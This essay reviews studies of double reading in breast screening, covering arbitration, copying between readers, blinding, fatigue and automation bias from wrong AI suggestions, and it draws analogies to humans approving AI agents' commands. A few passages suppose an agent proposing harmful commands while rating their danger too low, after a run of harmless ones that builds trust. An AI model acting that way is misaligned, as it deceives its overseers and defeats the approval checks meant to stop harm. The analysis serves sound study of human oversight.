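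Not all of these later cancers resulted from mistaken decisions. About 165 of the 30,242 women would have developed a detectable cancer anyway, at the rate among Norwegian women whom both radiologists had passed. The other 230 or so are harder to interpret. Women whom the discussion cleared had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer compared with women whom both readers had passed, after adjustment for age and for whether it was the woman's first screening. But the odds were also 1.8 times as high for women whom the programme recalled, tested and cleared. Some women are probably flagged because their breasts are harder to read or their risk is higher, so part of the excess would remain even with a perfect arbiter.

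In *Film reading in the East Midlands Breast Screening Programme* (2014), interval cancers followed 6.1 to 7.7 of every 1,000 screenings in which at least one reader had wanted a recall, and 2.9 of every 1,000 in which neither had. Reviewers of the old images classed 10.9% of the interval cancers in cases that a reader had flagged as false negatives, compared with 4.1% of the others. A case that one reader has flagged is thus more likely to involve a real miss, although most of the interval cancers in these cases were not clear misses.

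Apart from Norwich, the programmes in the table avoided roughly 75 to 80 false alarms for each later cancer, compared with 17 in the Dutch study. This difference doesn't show that groups are better arbiters than single readers. In Norway, a score of "probably benign" from one reader is enough to trigger a discussion, so many of the cases that groups dismissed were never serious candidates for recall. The Dutch study also counted every dismissed cancer at once, because all the women had been tested, while the other programmes count a cancer only if it appears during follow-up.

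*Misinterpreted Interval Arbitration Cancers*, Garnett's audit of a unit in Coventry, gives the best account of why arbiters dismiss cancers. Between 1991 and 2017, 37 of the unit's 6,071 arbitrated cases became interval cancers. The most common signs were an asymmetry between the breasts (14 cases) and calcium deposits (10). Some abnormalities showed clearly in only one of the two X-ray views, and the arbiters attributed them to how the breast was positioned. In other cases, they looked at earlier mammograms and concluded that little had changed. One arbiter mistook a suspicious area for a blood vessel lying over dense tissue. Each explanation was plausible, and most would have been right in similar cases without cancer.

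In 70% of the Coventry cases, the first reader had wanted to recall the woman, but the second reader and the arbiters overruled them. Garnett proposes an automatic alert at the woman's next screening to tell readers that colleagues disagreed about an earlier mammogram. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest inviting women back after one year instead of two if readers disagreed about them and a discussion then cleared them. In their data, this would have meant 27,008 extra screenings to look for 340 cancers, or about 80 for each cancer. Some of the tumours might still have been too small to see.

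## English and Scottish screening: how second readers follow the first

How often second readers copy the first matters because a copied recall can escape arbitration. Smith, who introduced the term "alliterative error", suggested that it happens because radiologists look up the earlier result before making up their own minds and then tend to adopt it, repeating both missed abnormalities and false alarms. This can happen even when the earlier opinion is the radiologist's own. Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, lists "satisfaction of report" as another name for alliterative error.

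### Second readers copied recalls but not passes

In the English records that Cooper and colleagues analysed, about a third of the women had a blinded second reader and the rest had an informed one, so we can look for both kinds of repetition. The percentages in the last row below are calculated from the published totals.

| | Blinded second reader | Informed second reader |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women the first reader recalled | 19,456 | 39,407 |
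| Second reader also recalled | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| Women the first reader passed | 363,034 | 697,294 |
| Second reader recalled anyway | 1.70% | 1.69% |

Second readers who knew the first reader's decision agreed with between five and six more of every 100 recalls than second readers who didn't know it. Knowing the decision made almost no difference when the first reader had passed the mammogram.

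The researchers then fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age, whether she had attended before, and differences between readers and between centres. For a woman of average age at her first screen, if the first reader recommended a recall, the modelled chance that the second reader agrees is 74.7% if informed and 69.8% if blinded. If the first reader passed her, the chance that the second reader recommends a recall is 2.32% if informed and 2.33% if blinded. The modelled percentages are higher than the raw ones, but the pattern is the same.

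Second readers may copy recalls but not passes because a recall is more surprising. About 1% of the women had cancer, compared with about 16% of those the first reader recalled and about 0.3% of those the first reader passed. A reader who already expects nearly every mammogram to be normal may hardly notice a colleague's pass.

The counts suggest that informed second readers' added recalls found missed cancers about as well as blinded readers' did. First readers missed about 1,060 cancers in the blinded group, and the second reader and arbiter together caught 289 of them, or 27%. In the informed group, they caught 584 of about 2,020, or 29%. (The totals include some women whom the first reader wanted to recall but the arbiter cleared.) These percentages are roughly c in the formula for a pair, the share that matters at an approval gate. In England, knowing that a colleague had passed a mammogram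 did not noticeably stop second readers from catching what the colleague had missed.

### How a copied recall skips arbitration

At most English centres, only disagreements go to arbitration, so the published counts give a rough idea of how many recalls skip it because the second reader copied the first. First readers recalled about 5% of women, and informed second readers agreed with an extra 5.6% of those recalls, so about three more women per 1,000 skipped arbitration. Assuming every agreed recall stood, arbiters in the blinded group recalled only 23% of the women the readers disagreed about. At that rate, they would have cleared at least two of those three women. The final recall rate was two per 1,000 higher with informed second readers, so copying is large enough to explain the difference.

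Most of the women affected are healthy. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) examined only blinded readings from the same trial, covering 401,682 women. Second readers agreed with 93% of the first reader's recalls when the woman had cancer, including tumours found up to and including the next screening, but only 55% when she did not. Of the 7,896 recalls that second readers disagreed with, 262 (3%) involved cancer. Readers mostly agree about real cancers without seeing each other's decisions, so a second reader who copies the first reader's recalls adds many false alarms and few cancers.

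The overall results fit this explanation:

| | Blinded | Informed | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% | <0.001 |
| Positive predictive value | 22.1% | 20.6% | <0.001 |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% | <0.001 |
| Sensitivity | 82.4% | 82.6% | 0.84 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 8.8 | 8.6 | 0.2 |

Second readers who knew the first reader's decision raised about two more false alarms per 1,000 women than blinded readers did, with no sign that they found more cancers. After adjustment, blinding was associated with 13% lower odds of recall for women who had been screened before, and about 8% lower odds for women at their first screen.

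The model gives an 83% probability that blinding is associated with a higher cancer detection rate, but the estimated increase in the odds of finding a cancer is only 3%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in sensitivity runs from about 1.6 percentage points in favour of informed reading to 1.3 in favour of blinded reading. This excludes a gain as large as the seven points measured in the Netherlands.

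### Why blinding had opposite effects in England and the Netherlands

Blinding raised the recall rate and sensitivity in the Dutch region, but in England it was associated with a lower recall rate and no change in sensitivity. The rules for handling disagreements explain much of this difference, because they determine what happens when a second reader copies the first.

| What the second reader copies | Dutch region: every disagreement leads to recall | England: an arbiter settles disagreements |
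|---|---|---|
| A recall | No effect, because one reader's recall is enough | The woman goes for tests without arbitration |
| A pass | The woman misses a recall that the second reader could have made alone | The arbiter never sees the case |

Copied recalls therefore do harm only in England, where blinding sends more doubtful recalls to an arbiter, who clears most of them. The Dutch researchers also found a slightly lower recall rate and a higher positive predictive value with blinding when they had a third reader judge the disagreements between the first two.

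Informed Dutch second readers appear to have added far fewer recalls of their own than blinded ones, while informed English second readers added just as many. The rules do not directly explain this difference, but the consequences of disagreeing may affect how willing people are to do it. A Dutch reader who wanted to recall a woman a colleague had passed was sending her to hospital on one person's judgement, whereas an English reader was only asking for another opinion.

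Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023) suggest a similar effect in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*. Norwegian radiologists may flag more cases than English ones because in Norway a discussion always follows, while an English reader knows that the woman will be recalled if the other reader agrees. Neither explanation has been tested directly. The Dutch gain in sensitivity was also imprecise, so some of the gap between the two countries may be due to chance.

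### Were the blinded centres different anyway?

The Dutch region alternated between blinded and informed second reading by month, but English centres and readers chose which to use, so their blinded and informed readings may have differed in other ways too. The first readers' recall rates suggest that they did. First readers recalled 5.09% of women when the second reader was blinded and 5.35% when the second reader was informed, a difference that copying can't explain because nobody had read the mammograms before them.

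Cooper and colleagues suggest that first readers may change their behaviour when they expect a colleague to see their decision, or that regular blinded reading may make people better readers. They also suggest that the centres that used blinding may have had more experienced staff or served different women. Cancer was slightly more common in the blinded group, at 10.8 per 1,000 women against 10.5. Even if the readers were equally good, that would produce more than a quarter of the difference in positive predictive value.

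To reduce the influence of differences between centres, the researchers repeated the analysis in six centres that used both methods, with 179,573 women. The odds of recall were still 12% lower with blinding, which makes those differences a less likely explanation. However, readers within a centre could still choose the method, and a centre counted as mixed even if only 5% of its readings used the less common one.

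The evidence that second readers copied recalls is stronger than the evidence that blinding improved the results. If readers in the informed group had simply been more willing to recall women, the second readers should also have recalled more of the women whom the first readers passed, but they did not. First readers in that group also recalled more women, presumably including more doubtful cases. This should have made agreement less likely, but agreement was higher.

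Comparing whole countries is even less reliable. Gommers and colleagues found that readers disagreed about 5.6% of examinations in Norway, 3.1% in England and 2.3% in Sweden. They suggest that Norwegian readers disagreed most because all of them were blinded. But most Swedish centres also blinded the second reader, and Swedish readers disagreed least. The Norwegian figure also counts a score of "probably benign" as a flag, which makes disagreements more common whether or not the second reader is blinded.

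### Seniority in Scotland

If a colleague's opinion influences second readers, it may matter whose opinion it is. De Vries and colleagues studied 83,265 screenings in the north-east of Scotland between 2015 and 2020, where second readers could choose to unblind themselves. The 11 readers had 1 to 20 years of experience.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

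kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Scottish pairs averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement was higher when the first reader had more experience (a correlation of 0.33) and lower when the second reader had more (−0.24). The strongest correlation (−0.40) was with the difference in experience, the second reader's years minus the first's. That difference accounts for about 16% of the variation in agreement across pairs.

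If two readers ignore each other's opinions, they should agree equally often whichever of them reads first. The study's eleven readers can form only 55 different couples, but it has 81 pairs of first and second readers, so many couples must appear in both orders. The researchers could compare the two roles for ten readers, and four of them had significantly different levels of agreement with the same partners depending on whether they read first or second. A more experienced first reader might be right more often, which would make even a blinded colleague agree more, but that cannot easily explain why the order matters.

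Kappa can be misleading when recalls are rare, as Quinn and colleagues show with the English readings. Readers agreed on 93.6% of first screens, where chance alone would have produced 83.3% agreement, and on 97.2% of later screens, where chance would have produced 92.8%. Kappa is 0.62 in both cases, although readers disagreed more than twice as often at first screens. Recall rates in the Scottish pairs ranged from 1.4% to 7.9%, so some of the variation in kappa may reflect how often a pair recalled women. This is less of a problem when comparing the same two people in both reading orders, since they probably saw similar cases.

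The study shows that agreement depends on seniority and order. It does not establish that second readers deferred to the first, because nobody recorded when they looked up the first opinion. Deference is plausible, since a newcomer has good reason to trust a colleague with 20 years of experience. But a newcomer who copies an expert may make more accurate decisions while adding nothing to the expert's judgment.

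Second readers may also defer more to people than to machines. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the marks that either another radiologist or an AI system had made on mammograms from 220 women. After adjusting for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had done that reading. The second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had marked and none that a human had. Deference may not explain the whole difference, because many of the AI's false alarms were harmless calcium deposits, which the radiologists rejected more readily than harmless lumps. More than a third of the women had cancer, so the readers were probably more alert than in routine screening.

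### No harm found, but little chance of finding it

de Vries and colleagues found no significant link between how much a pair agreed and how many women it recalled or how many cancers it found. They conclude that deference to senior colleagues had no visible effect on the service's results. But the study had little chance of detecting one.

The screenings led to 712 cancer diagnoses, or about nine per pair. With so few, chance would typically move a pair's detection rate up or down by about a third. The pair with the fewest readings read only 118 mammograms, and finding one cancer in that many would be normal. Detection rates across the pairs ranged from zero to 31 per 1,000, and most of that spread could be due to chance. The 81 pairs also came from the same 11 people, so they provide less evidence than 81 unrelated pairs would.

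The researchers left out interval cancers because there were too few per pair to analyse, so the study cannot measure sensitivity. A pair who copied each other's decisions not to recall women and missed several cancers would look the same in the data as a pair who read mammograms from healthier women. De Vries and colleagues say their data do not rule out a link between agreement and patient outcomes, and they warn that reading less independently may lower cancer detection.

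Pairs of readers with higher kappa clearly sent fewer cases to the arbiter, about nine fewer per 1,000 for each 0.1 rise. That saves work, but it is almost true by definition, since pairs that agree more have fewer disagreements to settle. The result doesn't show whether the arbiter would have corrected a mistake in those cases.

### Training newcomers

Despite these concerns, de Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could start as informed second readers, so that they can learn from an experienced colleague's decisions. The study did not measure whether anyone learned this way, but it found the most agreement when a less experienced person read after a more experienced one. A programme that adopted the idea should therefore not count the newcomer as a full second check.

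Quinn and colleagues report that England's guidelines already recommend pairing inexperienced readers with experienced ones, but who reads first also matters. English second readers seem to have been stronger than first readers. In the blinded group, they recalled fewer women (18,103 against 19,456) and found more cancers (3,226 against 3,066). Cooper and colleagues, who left trainees out of their data, suspect that senior staff read second more often. If the Scottish pattern holds in England, newcomers reading second would copy the first reader more than the average English second reader does.

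A newcomer could instead read first and see the senior colleague's decision afterwards. A newcomer who reads second could record a decision before seeing the first reader's, in line with Radiopaedia's advice to form an interpretation before looking at earlier reports. Either way, the newcomer can still compare answers with an expert, and the programme gets two separate opinions and a record of the newcomer's own mistakes, which informed reading would partly hide.

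## An English trial of reading order, and the evidence on fatigue

Two readers who don't see each other's decisions can still miss the same cancer, for example if both are tired when they reach it. In England, readers work through mammograms in batches, usually in the same order, so both may have been searching for up to half an hour when they reach the last woman's. If people detect less the longer they keep at a monotonous search, which psychologists call a vigilance decrement, both readers are more likely to miss a cancer in the last woman than in the first.

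A randomised trial called CO-OPS tested a simple remedy, having one reader start from the other end of the batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports the results for 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres, where 360 readers examined 37,688 batches. Cooper and colleagues later used the trial's records for their study of blinding.

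### Reading a batch from opposite ends

The screening software randomly assigned each batch to be read by the two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some same-order batches, both readers worked backwards, so a reader working backwards could not tell which group the batch belonged to.

The researchers expected an alert reader to flag some of the cancers that a tiring colleague had missed. Having the two readers work in opposite orders should therefore have led to more disagreements and, after arbitration, more recalls and more cancers found.

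| | Same order | Opposite orders | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women | 597,505 | 596,642 | |
| Cancers found | 0.87% | 0.88% | 0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% | −0.03 (−0.10 to 0.04) |
| Readers disagreed | 3.48% | 3.43% | −0.05 (−0.11 to 0.02) |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and the trial was large enough that a useful benefit is unlikely. The researchers had designed it to detect an increase of one cancer found per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, which lies just outside the confidence interval.

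Two things could have hidden a small effect. Readers did not follow the assigned order for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, and at most centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision. But opposite orders made no difference at the 16 centres whose software blinded the second reader, or for the first and last five women in each batch, where one reader should have been much fresher than the other.

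Reading cases in opposite orders might not help even if attention faded, for instance if tired readers mostly missed cancers that fresh readers also miss. So the researchers also examined how individual readers' performance changed during a batch.

### Fewer recalls, but as many cancers

First readers recalled 6.4% of the women at the start of a batch and 4.6% of those read 40th. Their odds of finding a cancer hardly changed over those 40 cases (odds ratio 0.99, confidence interval 0.93 to 1.05). The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main comparison.

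Part of the fall in recalls came from differences among the women screened rather than from changes in the readers. In a model that assumes a steady decline, the odds of recall fell by 17% over 40 cases, a smaller drop than the raw rates show. Adjusting for the women's ages and whether they had been screened before reduced the drop to 11%.

The fall in each reader's recalls did not show up in the trial's overall recall rate, because readers in both groups saw equal numbers of early and late cases. The researchers suggest that the order mainly affects which women are recalled. When both readers use the same order, the extra recalls cluster among the women whose cases are read first, while opposite orders spread them more evenly.

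### A stricter threshold or poorer discrimination

A reader's recall rate can fall without any loss of discrimination, the ability to tell breasts with cancer from healthy ones. Suppose every mammogram arouses some degree of suspicion, and the reader recalls the woman if that suspicion passes a threshold. Cancers arouse more suspicion on average, but some healthy breasts look more suspicious than some breasts with cancer. A reader who raises the threshold will therefore recall fewer healthy women but miss more cancers. A reader who is losing concentration may instead become worse at telling the two apart.

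Here is how the two would look for a reader who starts by catching 80% of cancers and recalling 5% of healthy women:

| | Cancers caught, out of 100 | Healthy women recalled, out of 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| At the start | 80 | 50 |
| Later, with a stricter threshold | 70 | 25 |
| Later, with poorer discrimination | 70 | 50 |

The reader misses ten more cancers in both cases, but false alarms halve in one and stay the same in the other, so we need to count false alarms as well as misses to tell which change has happened. Likewise, if developers refuse fewer of an agent's commands as a session goes on, we would need separate counts for harmful and harmless commands to tell why.

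A standard measure of discrimination, called d′ ("d-prime"), combines the two rates:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the table, d′ starts at 2.5, stays at 2.5 with the stricter threshold, and falls to 2.2 with poorer discrimination.

A stricter threshold still does harm, since the reader in the example misses just as many cancers, but it calls for a different remedy. Rest may help someone who can no longer tell good cases from bad, while someone whose threshold has drifted may only need a reminder of what a bad case looks like.

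In CO-OPS, false alarms fell and detection held steady, which would normally mean that discrimination had improved. The researchers also offer the simpler explanation that English readers may recall women on such slight suspicion that, when they become a little stricter, almost all the recalls they drop are false alarms.

### Sessions of up to 200 mammograms

Many readers go straight from one batch to the next, so some sessions are much longer than 40 cases. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, combined CO-OPS batches into one session when the reader took a break of less than 20 minutes between them. They also included cancers that appeared within three years of screening, so this time they could count misses.

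The modelled recall rate fell from 4.7% at the start of a session to 4.0% at the 40th woman and 3.2% at the 200th. Readers also sped up, from an average of 74 seconds per woman to 55. The recall rate fell whichever end of the list readers started from, so differences between the women cannot explain the trend.

The researchers found no significant change in cancer detection, but their estimate does not rule one out. The odds ratio was 0.998 for every five further mammograms, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 200 mammograms, that compounds to an 8% fall in the odds of finding a cancer, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

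A stricter threshold alone would cause a loss within that range. In the readers' first session of the day, specificity rose from 95.3% over the first 30 cases to 96.5% after the 90th. English first readers catch about 74% of cancers. If their d′ stayed the same, that rise in specificity would lower their sensitivity by four to five percentage points.

Norwegian readers did miss slightly more as they went on. In *Does it matter for the radiologists' performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) analysed 2.9 million readings by 148 radiologists. The values of d′ below are calculated from the paper's adjusted rates.

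| Position in the batch | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 88.6% | 94.8% | 2.83 |
| 150 | 85.9% | 95.9% | 2.82 |
| 300 | 82.4% | 96.8% | 2.78 |

The radiologists' ability to tell cancers from normal tissue barely changed over the first 150 mammograms, so nearly all of the lost sensitivity came from a stricter threshold for flagging a mammogram. Between the 10th and the 150th, they raised about 11 fewer false alarms and flagged 0.3 fewer cancers per 1,000 readings. The measured sensitivities are too high because the researchers had no data on interval cancers and could count a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer.

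In Norwegian batches, radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the first three positions and 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiographers or the first reader sometimes alerted other radiologists to suspicious cases, which those radiologists then read first. The team left the first three positions out of its models, but such a practice would mean that a batch was no longer a random sample. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues add in their 2024 paper that radiologists may also have put difficult cases aside for later.

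The Norwegian result is compatible with the English one, although the English researchers treat the two as partly at odds. Norwegian radiologists flagged 4.0 cancers per 1,000 readings at the 10th position and 3.6 at the 200th, a fall of 10%, which is well inside the English confidence interval. A modest rise in the threshold for flagging a case, which would make readers miss a few cancers but avoid many false alarms, would fit the data from both countries.

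### Warming up and being interrupted

Some of the change happens too early in a session to be fatigue. Abbey, Bandos and colleagues (2024), in *Changes in Reader Performance During Sequential Reading of Breast Cancer Screening*, studied 121,652 examinations by tomosynthesis, a newer kind of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. The 15 radiologists' false alarm rate fell from 15.5% at the first examination in a batch to 10.5% after three. Sensitivity was 82.6% at first and 84.2% later, a difference that could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for the women's characteristics, the time of day and other factors, the fall in false alarms was smaller, from 11.5% to 9.4%.

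Abbey and colleagues think the radiologists' vision adapts to how the images look, which makes anything unusual stand out. In an editorial described in AuntMinnie's *Batch reading of DBT exams leads to reader performance boost*, Iima and Satake suggest that radiologists may also adjust their threshold after seeing the first few cases.

If readers need a few cases to settle in, interruptions should set them back. Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care*, had nine radiologists read 150 mammograms, 25 of them with subtle cancers, both with and without interruptions. Interruptions raised the recall rate from 31.4% to 35.4% and lowered overall accuracy from 73.6% to 69.5%. These figures imply that false alarms rose from about 25% to 30% of the normal mammograms, while the radiologists caught about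 65% of the cancers in both conditions. With nine readers and 25 cancers, however, the study could easily have missed a small drop in detection.

Voluntary breaks also raise the recall rate again. In the English data, readers recalled about 5% of women just after a break of at least eight hours, compared with 4.7% when the researchers also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. Since breaks brought more false alarms and no clear gain in detection, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues advise letting readers choose their own breaks and read up to 200 women's mammograms in a row. The Norwegian team's results suggest a smaller maximum of about 60 to 70.

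### Why the laboratory predicted something else

The CO-OPS result surprised the researchers because psychologists had found vigilance decrements for 70 years. During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines after about 30 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth then reproduced the effect with volunteers who watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues point out that 40 cases take 20 to 30 minutes, by which time most of a typical decrement has already happened, so short batches seem an unlikely explanation. They also note that the readers were experienced specialists, who may tire less easily at their own job than volunteers do at an artificial task. Mistakes also have consequences in a clinic, which may keep people alert.

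Control over the pace may matter most, because a mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays on the screen until the reader has finished with it, and readers can rest when they want to. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014), an earlier re-analysis of laboratory tests, offers some support. It measured how readers' detection performance changed between the start and end of five sets of images.

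| Test set | Change in sensitivity (percentage points) | Change in specificity (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 27 mammograms | +15* | +8* |
| 50 mammograms | −7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | −1 | +27* |
| 100 chest X-rays | −8* | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | −41* | +3 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change. Readers clearly lost discrimination only on the CT scans (detailed X-rays that show the body in slices), where they missed far more lung nodules and raised only slightly fewer false alarms. The CT scans were also the only set that scrolled past at a fixed speed. But the set was long too, and the researchers had not designed any of these tests to study time on task.

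Studies in real workplaces have found few vigilance decrements. In their 2024 paper, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four studies of the question outside the laboratory, including the Norwegian one. The wartime radar report found a decrement, but a later study of 16 radar operators did not. At an airport, researchers planted images of fake threats among the real bags. Staff who could choose to continue for up to 60 minutes caught as many of these as staff who stopped after 20, but their detection declined over time when the bags came quickly.

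Rare targets may cause a similar problem without any fatigue. After a long run of normal images, people expect the next one to be normal, so they search for less time and need more evidence before they raise an alarm. The 2014 paper describes work by Wolfe and colleagues, who saw this in novices searching baggage images. Misses increased during the session when only 2% of bags held a target, but not when targets were common. Adding short bursts with many targets prevented the extra misses, which suggests that the novices could still see the targets but had come to need more evidence before reporting them.

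### Long days and night shifts

Detection can suffer after a day or night of work. In *Long radiology workdays reduce detection and accommodation accuracy*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues (2010) asked 40 radiologists and residents (doctors training in radiology) to look for fractures in 60 sets of bone X-rays, once before work and once after a day of reading. They measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a reader finds a random image with a fracture more suspicious than a random image without one. A perfect reader scores 1 and a guesser 0.5. The score doesn't depend on how suspicious an image must look before the reader reports a fracture, so a lower score means the reader is worse at telling the two kinds of image apart. The average fell from 0.885 before work to 0.852 after.

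After work, the readers' eyes also focused less accurately, and they reported more eye strain. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019) point out in *Fatigue in radiology* that nobody tested whether the readers with the most strain made the most mistakes. The strain may therefore not be the cause of the mistakes.

Their review suggests that a night shift reduces accuracy more than a day's work does. In an experiment by Hanna and colleagues, 12 radiologists and residents had an accuracy score of 0.926 on bone X-rays during a normal day and 0.806 on the morning after a night shift. Experience may partly protect against fatigue. *Do Long Radiology Workdays Affect Nodule Detection in Dynamic CT Interpretation?* (Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues, 2012) repeated the workday test with lung nodules, and accuracy fell again overall. According to the review, though, only the residents got significantly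 worse, from 79% to 75%. In another experiment, tired radiologists were as good as rested ones at finding major fractures on CT scans.

*Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), by Patel and colleagues, uses hospital records of 10,090 scans that senior doctors later checked. The 32 radiologists made a clinically important error in 2.0% of daytime scans and 3.0% of night-time scans. The night-time rate rose from 2.5% in the first half of the shift to 3.7% in the second.

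The difference is smaller in a much larger set of 5.9 million scans that an American company's radiologists read remotely. In *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023) found major errors in 0.13% of common scans by day and 0.14% overnight. For advanced scans, the rates were 0.15% and 0.23%, so tiredness may matter more when the task is harder. But an overall error rate can't show whether radiologists changed their threshold or discriminated less well, and patients scanned at night may be harder to diagnose.

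Long shifts have a similar pattern. *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, by Hanna and colleagues, reports 4,294 major errors in 2.9 million examinations, with errors peaking between 10 and 12 hours into the shift. Shifts with errors averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts. This difference is weak evidence of overload, because a busy shift has more chances for an error. If every examination carried the same risk, the shifts with errors would still have averaged about 121 examinations.

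In breast screening, the effect of a long day varies. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2020) found in *Time of day and mammographic reader performance* that sensitivity gradually fell and specificity rose during the day, so Norwegian radiologists became stricter about recalls over a day as well as over a batch. Less experienced American radiologists did the opposite. When those with up to five years' experience read tomosynthesis images, their odds of recalling a woman rose 11.5% with each hour, according to the Radiological Society of North America's report *Radiologist Fatigue, Experience Affect Breast Imaging Call Backs*. At that rate, the odds would more than double over eight hours. More experienced colleagues showed no such rise.

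Night work does not always bring more errors. *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists* describes an emergency department that limited shifts to 12 hours and gave its junior radiologists 24 hours off before a night shift and 48 hours off afterwards. Senior staff corrected a slightly smaller share of the juniors' night reports than of their day reports, though the difference could be due to chance. The workload was also lighter at night, at about 20 reports an hour compared with 26 by day, so either that or the rest could have kept the error rate down.

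## Experiments in which radiologists were shown wrong AI suggestions

Even a rested reader may miss a cancer when told there is nothing to find. Screening records give only a rough idea of how strongly a wrong first opinion influences the second reader, because nobody controlled when the first reader was wrong. In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people repeat them. Several teams have done this with suggestions from real or invented AI systems to look for automation bias, which is anchoring on a machine's output.

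### Right ten times, then wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale. The radiologists thought a new AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference (percentage points) |
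|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37 |

A simple model helps to interpret the last column. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a share f of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is right in a share q:

correct with a right suggestion = f + (1 − f) × q

correct with a wrong suggestion = (1 − f) × q

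Subtracting the second line from the first leaves f. On this model, the inexperienced radiologists took about 60% of their ratings from the suggestion, and the very experienced ones took 37%. Without suggestions, the two groups would have been right about 49% and 72% of the time. These figures are rough, because the model assumes that the two sets of mammograms were equally hard and that people follow right and wrong suggestions equally often. Even so, they show that the fall from 80% to 20% overstates the harm to inexperienced readers, because part of that gap comes from right suggestions raising their accuracy well above what they could have managed alone.

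The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists reason to trust the system more than its later accuracy justified. A system that was right 70% of the time, as this one was in the next 40 cases, would have about a 3% chance of getting the first ten right. Someone who approves an agent's commands may see a much longer run of harmless ones before the first dangerous one. That run is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since an agent that proposed something harmful once in every 100 commands would still have a 5% chance of proposing nothing harmful in the first 300. All the radiologists saw the same opening run, however, so the study can't show how much it contributed to their trust.

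The figures are not an estimate of what happens in clinics. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the system was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the ratings. If errors were rarer, radiologists would see fewer wrong suggestions but would not necessarily be better at rejecting them, since they might trust the system more. A rating can also be wrong by one category without changing whether the woman is recalled.

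Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) found a similar gap in a larger experiment, reported in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*. The 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms, and 8 of the 30 AI suggestions were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Most of them read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were less practised than screening readers.

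The radiologists also followed wrong suggestions more often when the suggested category was too low. In those cases, 73% of their ratings were too low as well, whereas 58% were too high when the suggestion was too high. There were only four suggestions of each kind, but the difference matters for approval gates because an agent that proposes a harmful action has also rated the danger too low.

### When the AI misses the cancer

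*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, *Radiology*, July 2026) tested this kind of error with a real AI system. Ten readers from Britain's screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms unaided. Six weeks later they read them again with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas and scores each one from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen many cases on which the system failed. It had missed the cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. It had correctly marked the cancer in 26 others and correctly passed six healthy women.

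On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% (ten cancers) unaided to 39% (five or six) with the AI.

Reviewing a scan on which the AI missed a cancer is like reviewing an agent's proposal to proceed, because the reviewer must notice a danger that nobody has pointed out. A false alarm is easier to check because the AI shows the radiologist where to look.

The two percentages also directly measure c, the share of the first reader's misses that the second reader catches. In screening, if an AI marks 80 of 100 cancers and the reader accepts all of those marks, a fall in c from 71% to 39% lowers the number of cancers found from 94 to 88. At an approval gate, where only c matters, the same fall would mean stopping 39 instead of 71 out of 100 harmful actions.

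The comparison with agent approvals is imperfect. The AI's all-clear was only the absence of a mark, which may be less persuasive than an agent's stated reasons, but a reviewer has much less to search in a short command than in a mammogram.

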